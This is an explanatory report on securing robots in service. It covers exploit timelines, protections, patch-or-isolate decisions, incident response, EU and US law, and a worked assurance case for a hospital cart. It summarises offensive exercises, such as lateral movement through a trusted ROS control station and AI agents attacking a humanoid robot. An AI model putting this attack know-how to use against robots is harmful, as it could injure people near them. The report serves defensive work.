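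For serious injuries, and for losses that would bankrupt the company or stop an essential public service, the operator should assume a compromise and pay for a design that withstands it. For losses the operator could survive, estimating ranges and a break-even point is enough. A plant with 5 million euros in reserve, for example, could survive a 24-hour stoppage but not a 60-hour one.

### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

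Attackers now exploit newly published flaws much sooner than they did a few years ago. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, uses a public collection of 3,549 flaws and the attack code for them to show how the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploit has changed:

| Year | Median time to first exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days |
| 2021 | 68 days |
| 2023 | 5.3 days |
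| 2025 | 0 days |

Suppose a plant installed updates every 90 days and judged in 2018 that it would usually patch flaws before attackers exploited them. By 2021, that judgement would have been wrong for more than half of the exploited flaws, although nothing at the plant had changed. Records from the EU's vulnerability database show a similar fall, from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 5 days for those published in 2023. These records add little independent support, since 99.8% of them also appear in the American catalogue of exploited flaws.

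AI did not cause most of this decline. Mayoral-Vilches notes that it came before AI agents were in general use, but expects them to eliminate whatever time defenders have left. Recent results make this plausible. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software for about $152 per task, and by March 2026 an AI agent had helped to find 38 flaws in three consumer robots. Estimates that assume attackers lack time or expertise are becoming harder to justify.

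These figures still don't show that the yearly chance of an attack on a given plant has risen as steeply. They cover only exploited flaws, and the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has fallen from about 1.5% to under 1%. If AI doubled the number of published flaws from 1,000 to 2,000 while the exploited share fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, exploited flaws would rise only from 15 to 18. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells an AI defence for robots, so he has an interest in the more alarming reading, though he sets out most of these limits himself.

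He also argues that EPSS and CVSS no longer help defenders decide what to fix first, because the flaws EPSS rated most dangerous were exploited later than others. That conclusion goes too far, because the data included only flaws that attackers had exploited. The comparison therefore tests whether the scores predict how soon attackers will exploit a flaw. Defenders mainly want to know which flaws attackers will exploit at all, and answering that would require data on the flaws they ignored.

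Some inputs to an estimate need updating more often than others. The hourly cost of downtime may stay accurate for a year or more, as may the restart time if the equipment stays the same. A CVSS base score also changes little, because FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the flaw. If an operator lowered the score because no attack code was public, that reduction can quickly become outdated. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding such threat information to the base score, but the operator then has to keep it current.

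In the cost example, suppose the plant starts with a 2% yearly chance of a 60-hour stoppage and decides against the standby server. If the chance doubled every year, it would pass the 2.5% threshold in about four months. Nobody knows the actual rate of increase, but a yearly review could easily come too late for a decision this close to its threshold. The plant should record the threshold with the decision, and review the decision whenever someone publishes a flaw or attack code for its fleet manager or opens a new remote connection to it.

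## Protecting, patching and restarting robots in service

After ranking its risks, an operator has to decide what to do about them. The table lists six common protections for a hospital cart.

| Protection | Attack path it breaks | Test | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network zones with controlled links | Office computer or guest Wi-Fi → cart | Try to reach the cart from every other zone | Traffic on a link that nobody approved |
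| Authenticated commands | Forged order → motors | Send a harmless order with no credentials, then with another cart's, then replay an old one | The cart follows an order that the fleet manager did not send |
| Signed updates | Altered software → cart's computer | Offer the cart an update with one harmless change, then an outdated one | The installed software differs from the manufacturer's release |
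| Speed and force limits that software cannot lift | Compromised computer → injury | Command more than the limit and measure with a separate instrument | A measurement above the limit |
| Vendor access only by appointment | Manufacturer's account → cart | Ask the vendor to connect unannounced | A remote session without a matching repair job |
| Manual fallback | Stopped fleet → patient without medicine | Switch the carts off for a shift | Urgent deliveries arrive late in the drill |

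Physical limits are the best choice against injuries because they work however the attacker gained control. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s carries 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone severely, according to Sabouri. If its gearing allows only 1 m/s, it carries 25 joules, because energy rises with the square of speed. On a robot arm, a clutch that slips above a set force similarly limits how hard the arm can push. These limits also make robots slower or weaker in everyday work, and they don't help if an attacker stops the fleet.

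A manual fallback does help then, but it takes a lot of staff. The hospital in the earlier example needs two porters on duty to cover its carts' urgent deliveries. Around the clock, that takes 336 hours a week, or nine full-time porters before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), government guidance for critical services, sets a target of running vital systems for three months while cut off from the internet and other networks. The carts might keep working while cut off if their fleet manager is in the building and needs no outside service. The hospital should test this by cutting those connections for a day before it plans for nine porters.

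### How attackers crossed a divided network

Network zones cost less than new robots and can protect old machines that nobody can update, but they have to let some traffic through. In a 2020 exercise on ROS-Industrial, a set of ROS packages for factory robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled a developer's computer on the office side of a network divided into zones. That computer held keys to the central control station, a common arrangement that makes it easier to start programs remotely. The station was allowed to command the robots, so the attacker used it to take over five of the six.

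Protection software on some robot controllers blocked direct attacks but accepted harmful commands from control stations it had learned to treat as trusted. The team reports that it could not take over one protected robot that worked outside the ROS network, but the paper's summary table lists all six robots as affected by the last attack.

Those results are now out of date, and the ROS maintainers repaired the main flaw within 30 hours of receiving a proposed fix. But the same attack path could still work at any site where an office computer can log in to a trusted control station. Testers should therefore start from each trusted machine as well as from outside.

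Newer software does not by itself prevent unauthenticated commands. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026), which tested AI-run attacks on a simulated robot manufacturing network, notes that authentication in ROS 2 is optional and not always switched on. The simulated network also had a bridge between ROS 1 and ROS 2 robots. At a site with such a bridge, authentication on the ROS 2 side achieves little if the bridge passes on unauthenticated commands from the ROS 1 side.

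Zones can also change during an attack. In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026) put three small wheeled robots behind a gateway that could move any of them into quarantine. After the researchers marked a robot as infected, none of the 17 test messages its controller sent reached it. This is good evidence that quarantine blocks traffic between a robot and its controller, but weaker evidence that the rest of a fleet would keep working, because the results list all three robots as quarantined.

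The system checked for infected robots every five minutes by default, and a robot moving at 1 m/s can travel 300 metres in that time. Quarantine can slow an attack's spread through a fleet, but it can't replace an emergency stop. The experiment did not include the detector needed to detect an infection. The gateway also would not block a Bluetooth attack like the one on the Unitree G1. Clearing the infection mark restored access immediately, so a site should require proof that somebody has cleaned the robot before anyone clears the mark. The gateway's maker co-wrote the study.

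### Commands, updates and the manufacturer's access

Authentication stops strangers from sending commands to a robot, but it does not stop an intruder who has gained access to a trusted machine. Buyers can at least ask for controllers that an outside body has checked. The robot arm maker KUKA (2026) announced the first robot controller certified to security level 2 under IEC 62443-4-2, the component standard in the IEC 62443 series. The certificate is evidence of the controller's security, but a factory can still weaken that security by giving everyone on a shift the same password.

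The manufacturer signs an update with a secret key, producing a signature that is valid only for that exact file. The robot checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses the file if anyone has altered it. An old update still has a valid signature, so without a version check, an attacker could reinstall software with a known flaw. The test in the table includes an old update for this reason.

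Remote access by the manufacturer speeds up repairs, and a site that closes it may wait a day for a technician. But a permanent connection lets in anybody who takes over the manufacturer's account, and the owner may not know the connection exists, as with the undocumented service in the Unitree Go1. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* recommends bringing permanent vendor connections under the site's control and recording their use. To do this, staff can open the connection for a named engineer and a particular repair, then close it.

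### Exercises with AI attackers and simulated robots

An attack exercise shows whether the protections work together. In the most relevant recent exercise, Mayoral-Vilches set an AI attacker against a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower, with and without an AI defender on the robot. With the defender running, the attacker achieved 14% of its objectives on the humanoid, down from 79%, and 8% on the mower, down from 75%. It never gained control of a safety-critical function while the defender was running.

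The drop is large, but Mayoral-Vilches's company sells the defender, so an independent team should repeat the test. He also acknowledges that the defender is a new target for attackers. On the humanoid, it replaces encryption keys automatically, and a mistaken replacement could presumably lock out legitimate operators. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of AI in industrial control. A site should let such a defender block connections but not change safety settings.

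In a simulated copy of a site, testers can try attacks that would be too dangerous on working robots. VicOne announced a simulation of two small robots for up to 80 teams at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, with tasks such as misleading a robot's camera or tampering with its AI model. The announcement came before the event and includes no results.

A simulated copy of a site is useful only if it includes the site's security weaknesses. The 2020 attackers needed a key left on a developer's computer, which an idealized simulation would probably have omitted. Testers should copy the actual accounts, keys and firewall rules, find an attack path in the simulation, and then try its least dangerous steps on one physical robot in a closed area. The simulation can't show whether the emergency stop's wiring is intact.

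### When to patch and when to isolate

A site may have to repeat safety checks after installing a fix. Rockwell Automation's *Firmware Upgrade Guidelines for Safety Controllers* tells users to read the release notes for every version between the old and new ones, assess the hazards of each relevant change, and decide what to retest. They must also remove the safety signature, a code that identifies the validated program, and generate a new one. The new firmware may translate even an unchanged program differently. Users have to unlock a locked controller before updating it, so somebody should check afterwards that it is locked again.

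A patch can also halt operations at a site. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that experts thought rushed patches were a likely factor in that month's large outages. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) only partly supports this view. It lists the stated causes as security patches and maintenance at the US National Security Agency, a faulty internal update at Apple, and overloaded old equipment at the aviation regulator.

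The Microsoft outage is the most useful example for robot operators. The company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). A week of testing might not have revealed such a defect. Operators should therefore keep the previous version ready and isolate any robot that has to return to it, since this will also bring back the flaw that the update fixed.

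Delaying patches is also risky. Britain's cyber agency warned in May 2026 of a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Finding flaws faster does not necessarily bring fixes sooner. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes two cases from 2026, in software for medical images and for electrical substations. The maintainers began publishing code fixes within a day of confirming the flaws, but the official warnings followed seven and 11 weeks later. In the meantime, an attacker could study the fixes while most users did not know they mattered. The imaging software never got a numbered release that included them.

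The choice can be put in figures for the invented plant from the cost example, where an hour's stoppage costs 120,000 euros and a successful attack stops work for 60 hours. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping the plant for ten hours, and two weeks of testing would remove that risk:

Expected cost of patching now = 0.02 × 10 × €120,000 = €24,000

Chance of attack at which waiting costs the same = €24,000 / €7,200,000 ≈ 0.33%

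That 0.33% chance in two weeks corresponds to about 8.7% a year if it is spread evenly over the year. The plant's highest estimate was 8%, which is below that level, so it should normally test the patch first. Once attack code for its fleet manager is public, the chance could be far higher, and the plant should patch or isolate the fleet manager at once.

Few flaws are that urgent. The Straits Times reports 1,363 flaws known to have been exploited, compared with 100,000 published in 2026, or about 1.4%. In June, CISA told US federal agencies to prioritize flaws by four factors: how exposed the device is, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attacks can be automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the worst combinations of these factors and must check for signs of intrusion, while some low-risk flaws can wait until the next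 major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Robot operators should also consider whether the robot could hurt someone.

Isolation is better than patching when the robot can do its work without the vulnerable connection and the fix is missing, untested or likely to affect a safety function. It may be the only lasting option for a machine whose maker has stopped supporting it. If the robot needs the connection, the site can sometimes put a small filtering device in the cable, which NIST suggests for equipment that nobody can update. Patching is better when the attack comes through something the robot can't do without, such as its camera or its orders, or when an intruder may already be inside the zone. Either way, Agarwal recommends giving each flaw a named owner and a decision date, so that "waiting on vendor" does not become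 permanent.

### Raising the alarm early enough

Detecting an attack is of little use if it is too late to prevent the harm. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, give an example from a small manufacturing testbed where two robots take turns at a kiln. An attacker speeds one robot up in small, permitted steps until the gap between them is too short. The alarm sounds, the system blocks the attacker, and the operator slows the robot as instructed, but the robots still collide. An emergency stop could make the robot drop its workpiece.

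The arithmetic is clearer in their water tank, which overflows at level 100. By the time recovery began, the level was 96 and rising by 1.5 a second, and the inlet valve took three seconds to close:

96 + 1.5 × 3 = 100.5

Recovery had to begin by 95.5. A robot site can calculate its own deadline the same way, from the distance between two machines, their closing speed, and the time that staff and brakes need.

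Abbas and colleagues used an AI model to propose attacks and ran them on a simulated controller. In 392 of 517 scenarios (76%), the planned recovery failed or created a new danger. The tool searched for such cases, so 76% is not the share of ordinary attacks that would succeed. But engineers at a working fertiliser plant confirmed one of its findings, which suggests that the problem exists outside the simulation. Because recovery can fail, a drill should start with the first manipulated command and continue past the alarm until the robot is safe.

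### Responding to a suspected compromise

Staff should first bring the robot to its safe state using the controls on the machine itself, because an intruder may control the network. For a legged robot, this usually means lowering the body before cutting power. Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs, so disconnecting it from the network there could make it fall.

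Next, staff isolate the robot without cutting its safety links. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has requirements for safety data sent over networks, according to ELE Times, so one cable may carry both the fleet manager's commands and the signal that a gate is open. Unplugging that cable should stop the robot, which is fine for an empty welding arm but not for one holding a heavy part over a worker. The site should mark in advance which links staff may cut. If safety signals and the fleet manager's traffic share a cable, the site should block only the fleet manager's traffic. Staff also have to switch off the robot's own Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and isolate other robots that could be compromised in the same way.

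After an incident, staff should copy the robot's logs, programs and settings before a restart overwrites them. Switching off the power erases anything stored only in the robot's working memory, but staff should not leave a dangerous robot running to save evidence. The firewall, fleet manager and security cameras keep separate records. Staff should note how far each system's clock is wrong, since a two-minute error can make a harmful command seem to follow the movement it caused.

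Those records help investigators tell an attack from a malfunction. If a motor moved without a recorded command, a faulty drive is a plausible cause, unless someone has altered the log. If the robot received a command that the fleet manager never sent, an intruder is more likely. If several robots failed in the same minute, the cause could be an attack or a bad update, so the investigator should check what was installed that day. NIST wants control-system staff to help interpret alerts because they know what normal traffic looks like.

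The site often won't know for certain whether an unexplained movement was caused by an attack or a malfunction. Suppose one in 200 unexplained movements is an attack, and an unknown login just before the movement is 50 times as likely in an attack as in a malfunction. Finding such a login raises the chance of an attack from 0.5% to about 20%. A malfunction is still more likely, but a 20% chance of an attack is far too high to put the robot back to work. The site should treat the event as an attack until it has a better explanation. Legal deadlines for reporting the event may already be running.

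### Restarting in stages

Before a restart, a technician compares the robot's programs, safety settings and scanner zones with trusted copies. The copies must date from before the earliest sign of intrusion, so it helps to follow NIST's advice to keep several layers of backups from different times. The technician should read the robot's memory with separate equipment rather than rely on the version the robot reports. If that is impossible, the site should reinstall the software from trusted media or replace the computer.

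A robot whose files match may still move incorrectly, so the site should test its movement by having an arm touch a fixed metal pin at several angles, or a cart stop at a measured line. The site must also close the path the attacker used and change every password and key the robot held, or the attacker can quickly get back in.

The restart can then go in four stages:

1. One robot runs without a load in a closed area, disconnected from the fleet manager, while staff test every safety function.
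2. Staff reconnect it to a fleet manager that they have also checked or rebuilt.
3. It does normal work for a full shift at reduced speed, with an observer beside the emergency stop.
4. The other robots return in small groups, after the same checks.

Any unexplained command or movement sends the whole group back to the first stage.

One named person should authorise the restart, normally the manager responsible for the operation. That manager should need written agreement from the safety engineer, who confirms that the safety functions passed their tests, and from the security lead, who confirms that the attacker's way in is closed. Either can refuse, and the manager can't overrule them to meet a production target. The manufacturer's engineer can supply evidence but shouldn't make the decision, because the manufacturer doesn't know who will be standing next to the robot. In a hospital, a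 senior clinician should also agree before a robot returns to patients. Each of these people needs a deputy on the night shift, or a tired supervisor whose line has stopped will decide alone.

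## Meeting the law and judging the assurance case

Before a robot enters service, its manufacturer has to show that it meets the law, and its operator has to decide whether it is safe enough for the site. The law helps with the operator's decision less than buyers may expect, because in December 2026 several new European rules do not apply yet, and each covers only some robots and some kinds of harm.

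### Machinery law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its section on protection against corruption has four main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them adequately against accidental and deliberate changes.
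- The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover the five years after each upload. A robot like the older MiR models, whose safety program researchers changed over the robot's own wireless network, would be very hard to justify under these rules.

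The Regulation does not define "adequately" or "reasonably foreseeable". The draft standard EN 50742 is meant to make these terms concrete with graded protection levels. Authorities assume that a manufacturer that follows a standard has met the law (a "presumption of conformity"), but only after the European Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The testing company Intertek (2026) points out that most other machinery standards do not cover corruption, so they will not fill the gap.

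A missing standard can make an outside inspection compulsory. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) explain when a manufacturer needs a notified body, which is a government-approved independent inspector. A manufacturer that sells safety controllers or person-detecting scanners as separate products can declare conformity itself only if it fully applies listed standards that cover every relevant requirement. Safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning always require a notified body. A cart maker can avoid the second rule by using the learned model to plan routes and a conventional scanner and controller to stop the cart, which is also the safer design.

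In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* asked the European Commission to delay the rules on corruption and on the five-year log until December 2027. It argued that the standards would come too late and that manufacturers would have to redesign and certify their products twice. The European trade union confederation ETUC strongly opposed any delay. The Commission said in April that it did not foresee one, and in November the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas, in *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, still gave 20 January 2027 as the start date.

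The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the rules for robots that use AI by exempting machinery from most of the direct duties in the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems intended solely for automation or convenience. The maker of a humanoid could therefore describe the model that moves its arms as automation, even though a wrong movement could break someone's wrist. The robot as a whole would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation, but a buyer should not assume that anyone has assessed the model as a safety component.

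### Security duties after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of software components, and supply security updates for a stated support period, normally at least five years. A robot can last more than ten years, so the buyer should check when support ends before signing.

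One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, including those in products they sold years ago. They notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA at the same time, through one online platform, as ComplexDiscovery explains. The deadlines are:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
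- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notification

If a robot maker learns at 5 p.m. on a Friday that somebody is hijacking its carts, it must send the early warning by 5 p.m. on Saturday and the fuller notification by 5 p.m. on Monday. The company therefore needs someone on call at weekends who can recognise an attack and has permission to report it.

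Many of the flaws that researchers find never trigger this deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher uses to break into their own humanoid doesn't meet that test. The flaw that let someone shout abuse through a stranger's Ecovacs vacuum would meet it if the same thing happened now. An operator that wants to hear about flaws before anybody exploits them has to require this in the purchase contract.

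Official summaries can mislead operators about who must report. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, but ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) names only manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, the organisations that look after open-source software. A hospital that only uses carts has no duty under this Act, but it may have one under NIS2, the EU's security law for essential services, which has its own 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

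### Liability, medical devices and industrial robots

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for an injury that a missing security update made possible if supplying the update was within its control. A hacker's contribution to the injury does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation could therefore become important evidence for either side. Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so a factory can't use it to recover profit lost when a line stops.

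Since March 2023, section 524B of the federal drug and device law has given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specific powers over the security of connected medical devices. A company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws, show reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure, and list its software components. It must also patch critical flaws as soon as possible. These rules cover a new surgical robot but generally not a cart that carries linen and medicine, because the cart doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

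The best-known robot safety standard, ISO 10218:2025, does not cover the cart either. It excludes medical robots, robots that care for people, and service robots in places open to the public. A cart maker may have to use ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, or ISO 13482, for service robots. A seller's claim that a hospital robot "meets ISO 10218" may be true of its arm, but the standard does not cover the robot's use on a ward.

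| Rule | Applies from | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA section 524B | March 2023 | Connected medical devices, US | Delivery carts |
| ISO 10218:2025 | 2025, voluntary | Industrial robots | Medical and public-service robots |
| CRA, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Flaws nobody has exploited |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Compensation for people | Lost production |
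| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Injuries from new machines | Road cars, military robots, stopped services |
| CRA, other duties | 11 December 2027 | Security of new digital products | Medical devices and cars, which have their own laws |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in machines | Not yet written |

The largest gap concerns robots already in use. A cart a hospital buys this month falls under the 2006 directive, which has no section on corruption, and it may still be running in 2036. A cart first sold in March 2027 has to resist corruption that could injure someone, but for nearly nine more months no general EU law will require its maker to supply security updates. The dates apply to each machine rather than each model, so a hospital that can wait until late January for delivery gets a cart covered by the stronger machinery rules without paying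 for a new design.

Neither these product rules nor the restrictions on foreign robots require the manufacturer to show that a ward can cope when its carts stop, so the operator has to supply that part of the proof.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The operator can set out its proof in an assurance case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a structured hierarchy of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the cart stops before it hits anyone". The evidence might be measured stopping distances. The argument explains why those distances support the claim, for example because the testers used the heaviest load and the most slippery floor on the cart's route.

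Writing the argument down is useful because most of the mistakes are in it and are easy to miss. For example, a stopping test on an empty cart can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how a full one will stop.

A case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, which Gohar and colleagues cite, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe and looked for support for that conclusion.

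### A short case for a hospital cart

The top claim for the hospital's carts could be that no single compromised computer can cause serious injury. The claim needs to specify the cart and its use. In this example, the cart weighs up to 300 kg loaded, runs one named software version, and works in the corridors and on the wards of one building. Its gearing limits it to 1 m/s, and its safety controller has its own scanner and speed sensor. The pass marks in the table are invented.

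| | Claim | Argument | Test results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hostile main computer cannot seriously injure anyone | The safety controller cuts motor power whenever a person is too close | In 300 runs at dummies that stand, sit or step out, the loaded cart always stops at least 10 cm short; the computer cannot restart the motors after an emergency stop |
| 2 | A hostile fleet manager, tablet or cloud server cannot do more than a hostile main computer | Each reaches the wheels only through the main computer | Testers try to reach the motors and the safety controller directly from each one, and fail |
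| 3 | A hostile safety controller cannot seriously injure anyone | It can withhold a stop but cannot turn the wheels; the main computer still brakes, and stops pushing on contact | In 50 collisions with a dummy that measures force, with the safety controller set never to intervene, the force stays under the limit; top speed stays at 1 m/s on the steepest ramp |
| 4 | No single computer can alter both the main computer and the safety controller | The safety controller's programming port is disconnected in normal use | Attempts to write to it from the main computer and every network fail; its program and scanner settings match the approved copies |

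The fourth claim is necessary because the first and third each rely on one computer being uncompromised. An attacker who controlled both computers could make the robot pin someone against a wall and keep pushing.

Three hundred runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the cart fails in fewer than 1% of encounters like those in the test. This falls far short of showing a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the case also needs the reliability calculation for the safety controller's hardware. That calculation covers worn relays, but the runs are still needed to show that the parts are installed and configured correctly.

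### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Gohar and colleagues phrase defeaters with the word "unless". For example, a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They sorted defeaters into seven kinds, using ten papers that contained six safety arguments. That sample is small and drones are heavily represented in it. They also warn that a fixed list may discourage reviewers from thinking of new defeaters, but it is still a much better starting point than no list. The table applies all seven kinds to the cart.

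| Kind of defeater | The case holds, unless… | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | …its real basis is five years without an injury | It rests on tests, not on a clean record | Answered |
| Contextual | …a technician leaves the programming cable plugged in | Staff check the port after every visit | Answered while they keep checking |
| Structural | …both computers share a network | The port is disconnected, and attempts to write failed | Answered |
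| Structural | …one maintenance laptop programs both computers | Use a separate laptop for each | Open until the hospital does so |
| Evidence validity | …the stopping tests predate the present brakes | Repeat the tests | Open until then |
| Evidence validity | …the force limit suits healthy adults only | None yet | Open |
| Requirements | …a hostile fleet manager delays blood and a patient dies | None of the four claims covers this | Open |
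| Adversarial | …an intruder takes over two computers | The top claim covers only one | Open |
| Uncertainty | …a new AI model in the planner behaves differently | Claim 1 already assumes the worst of it; claim 3 does not | Half answered |

The technician's laptop is the most damaging entry because it makes the top claim false as written. If compromised, this single computer can alter both of the computers that are supposed to check each other. The testers missed it because they started from the equipment that is always connected. A second laptop costs little. The hospital should also read out the safety program with separate equipment after each visit, in case somebody uses the wrong laptop.

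The force limit rests on the untested assumption that patients can tolerate the same contact as healthy adults. ISO 10218 now sets limits for contact between robots and people, based on tests of when pressure starts to hurt healthy adults. A hospital might use those limits in its collision tests, but a push that a nurse would barely notice could badly hurt an 85-year-old with brittle bones. The standard's exclusion of healthcare therefore matters for patient safety as well as for legal compliance.

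The changed model shows the benefit of assuming a compromise. Claim 1 assumes that the main computer is compromised, so a new planner cannot weaken the claim, however oddly it behaves. Claim 3 relies on the same computer to brake and to stop pushing. If the new model brakes half a second later, the 50 collision results no longer apply to the cart.

The delayed blood delivery needs a different remedy. The hospital can narrow the top claim to injuries that the cart causes by moving, and write a second case for late and wrong deliveries, with evidence from its porter drills. Narrowing the claim without writing the second case would be dishonest.

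A clutch that slips before the wheels can push too hard would help with both the laptop and the intruder with two computers, because no program can override it. But a 300 kg cart needs about 147 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg, just to climb a 1-in-20 ramp. A clutch that lets the cart climb the ramp also lets it press that hard on a patient's leg. The hospital might have to choose between lighter loads and routes without ramps.

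Once the hospital has bought the second laptop and repeated the stopping tests, it would have good grounds to use the carts in supply corridors, where most people are staff who can step aside, but not yet to use them beside beds. A named person in authority also has to accept the risk of an attack on two computers or pay to reduce it.

### Certificates and newly found flaws

Mayoral-Vilches objects that certification assesses a product at one moment, while AI tools keep finding flaws. Under the CRA, a product must have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale. An AI agent may find one the following week, at a cost on the order of $100 per attempt. The product would be unchanged and its certificate still formally correct, but the certificate would no longer help the buyer much in judging the danger. Agents don't need to be especially good at this to find new flaws. In a test he cites,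 they succeeded on only about 20% of 1,507 known flaws but also found 34 that nobody had reported. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The objection is right about the certificate but less convincing about the law as a whole, because the CRA also requires manufacturers to handle new flaws throughout the support period. Mayoral-Vilches replies that this works only if fixes arrive before attackers exploit the flaws, and that even a diligent manufacturer can now be too slow. He proposes continuous conformity, in which AI agents, such as the defender his company sells, keep testing and protecting the product after its sale.

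How much this matters depends on the case's claims. If the top claim is that the cart has no exploitable flaws, discovering one refutes it. The hospital cart's case already assumes that an attacker controls the main computer, so another flaw there does not refute claim 1. A flaw that opens a path from the main computer to the safety controller would undermine claim 4 and therefore the whole case. The hospital still has to read announcements of new flaws, but far fewer of them threaten its case.

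Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a way to keep a case current. They treat the approved condition of a robot as a region, B, and measure how far its present state, S(t), has moved outside it:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance from the approved region is zero while the robot stays inside it. Suppose the approved region for a cart requires a stopping margin of at least 10 cm. Monthly results of 14, 12 and 11 cm are all inside the region, though the margin is shrinking and an engineer should already be looking at the brakes. A result of 9 cm is 1 cm outside and calls for an agreed response, such as a lower speed until someone repairs the brakes.

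Real robots have many such measurements, and Eide and Holt accept that nobody can combine them into one reliable number. They sort the measurements by whether they track changes in the model, the robot's abilities, its daily work or its surroundings. Changes in the surroundings need a different response, which is to test again under the new conditions or change the permitted area. If a new clinic doubles the number of visitors in a corridor, for example, the cart may be working exactly as before, but the tests no longer represent the place where it works. Eide and Holt also want any confirmed failure to become a compulsory test in later approvals, which is sensible and takes little extra work. A collision or an excessive force should still stop the robot at once, whatever the other measurements show.

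Updating a case with every change is practical if each result in the case lists what it depends on, because only the affected tests need repeating. At five minutes a run, repeating all 350 runs for the cart takes 29 hours. A new planner model affects only the 50 collision tests, which take a little over four hours. With monthly updates, repeating only those tests saves about 300 hours a year. The FDA permits something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and changes within the plan then need no new application.

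### When to reopen the case

Legal triggers are too narrow to rely on alone, so a hospital should add its own. Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or raises a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that installed a different planner could weaken claim 3 without making a substantial modification, because the remedy might be a slower speed rather than a new guard.

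| Event | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| New planner software or AI model | Claim 3 |
| New safety program, scanner settings or brakes | Claims 1, 3 and 4 |
| New network link, remote access or maintenance device | Claims 2 and 4 |
| Published flaw in the safety controller or its connections | Claim 4, the same day |
| Heavier loads, steeper ramps, a new ward or more visitors | The stated use, then claims 1 and 3 |
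| Unexplained movement, near miss or failed test | The whole case |
| End of the manufacturer's support | Every claim that relies on updates |
| A result passes its expiry date | That result and any claim above it |

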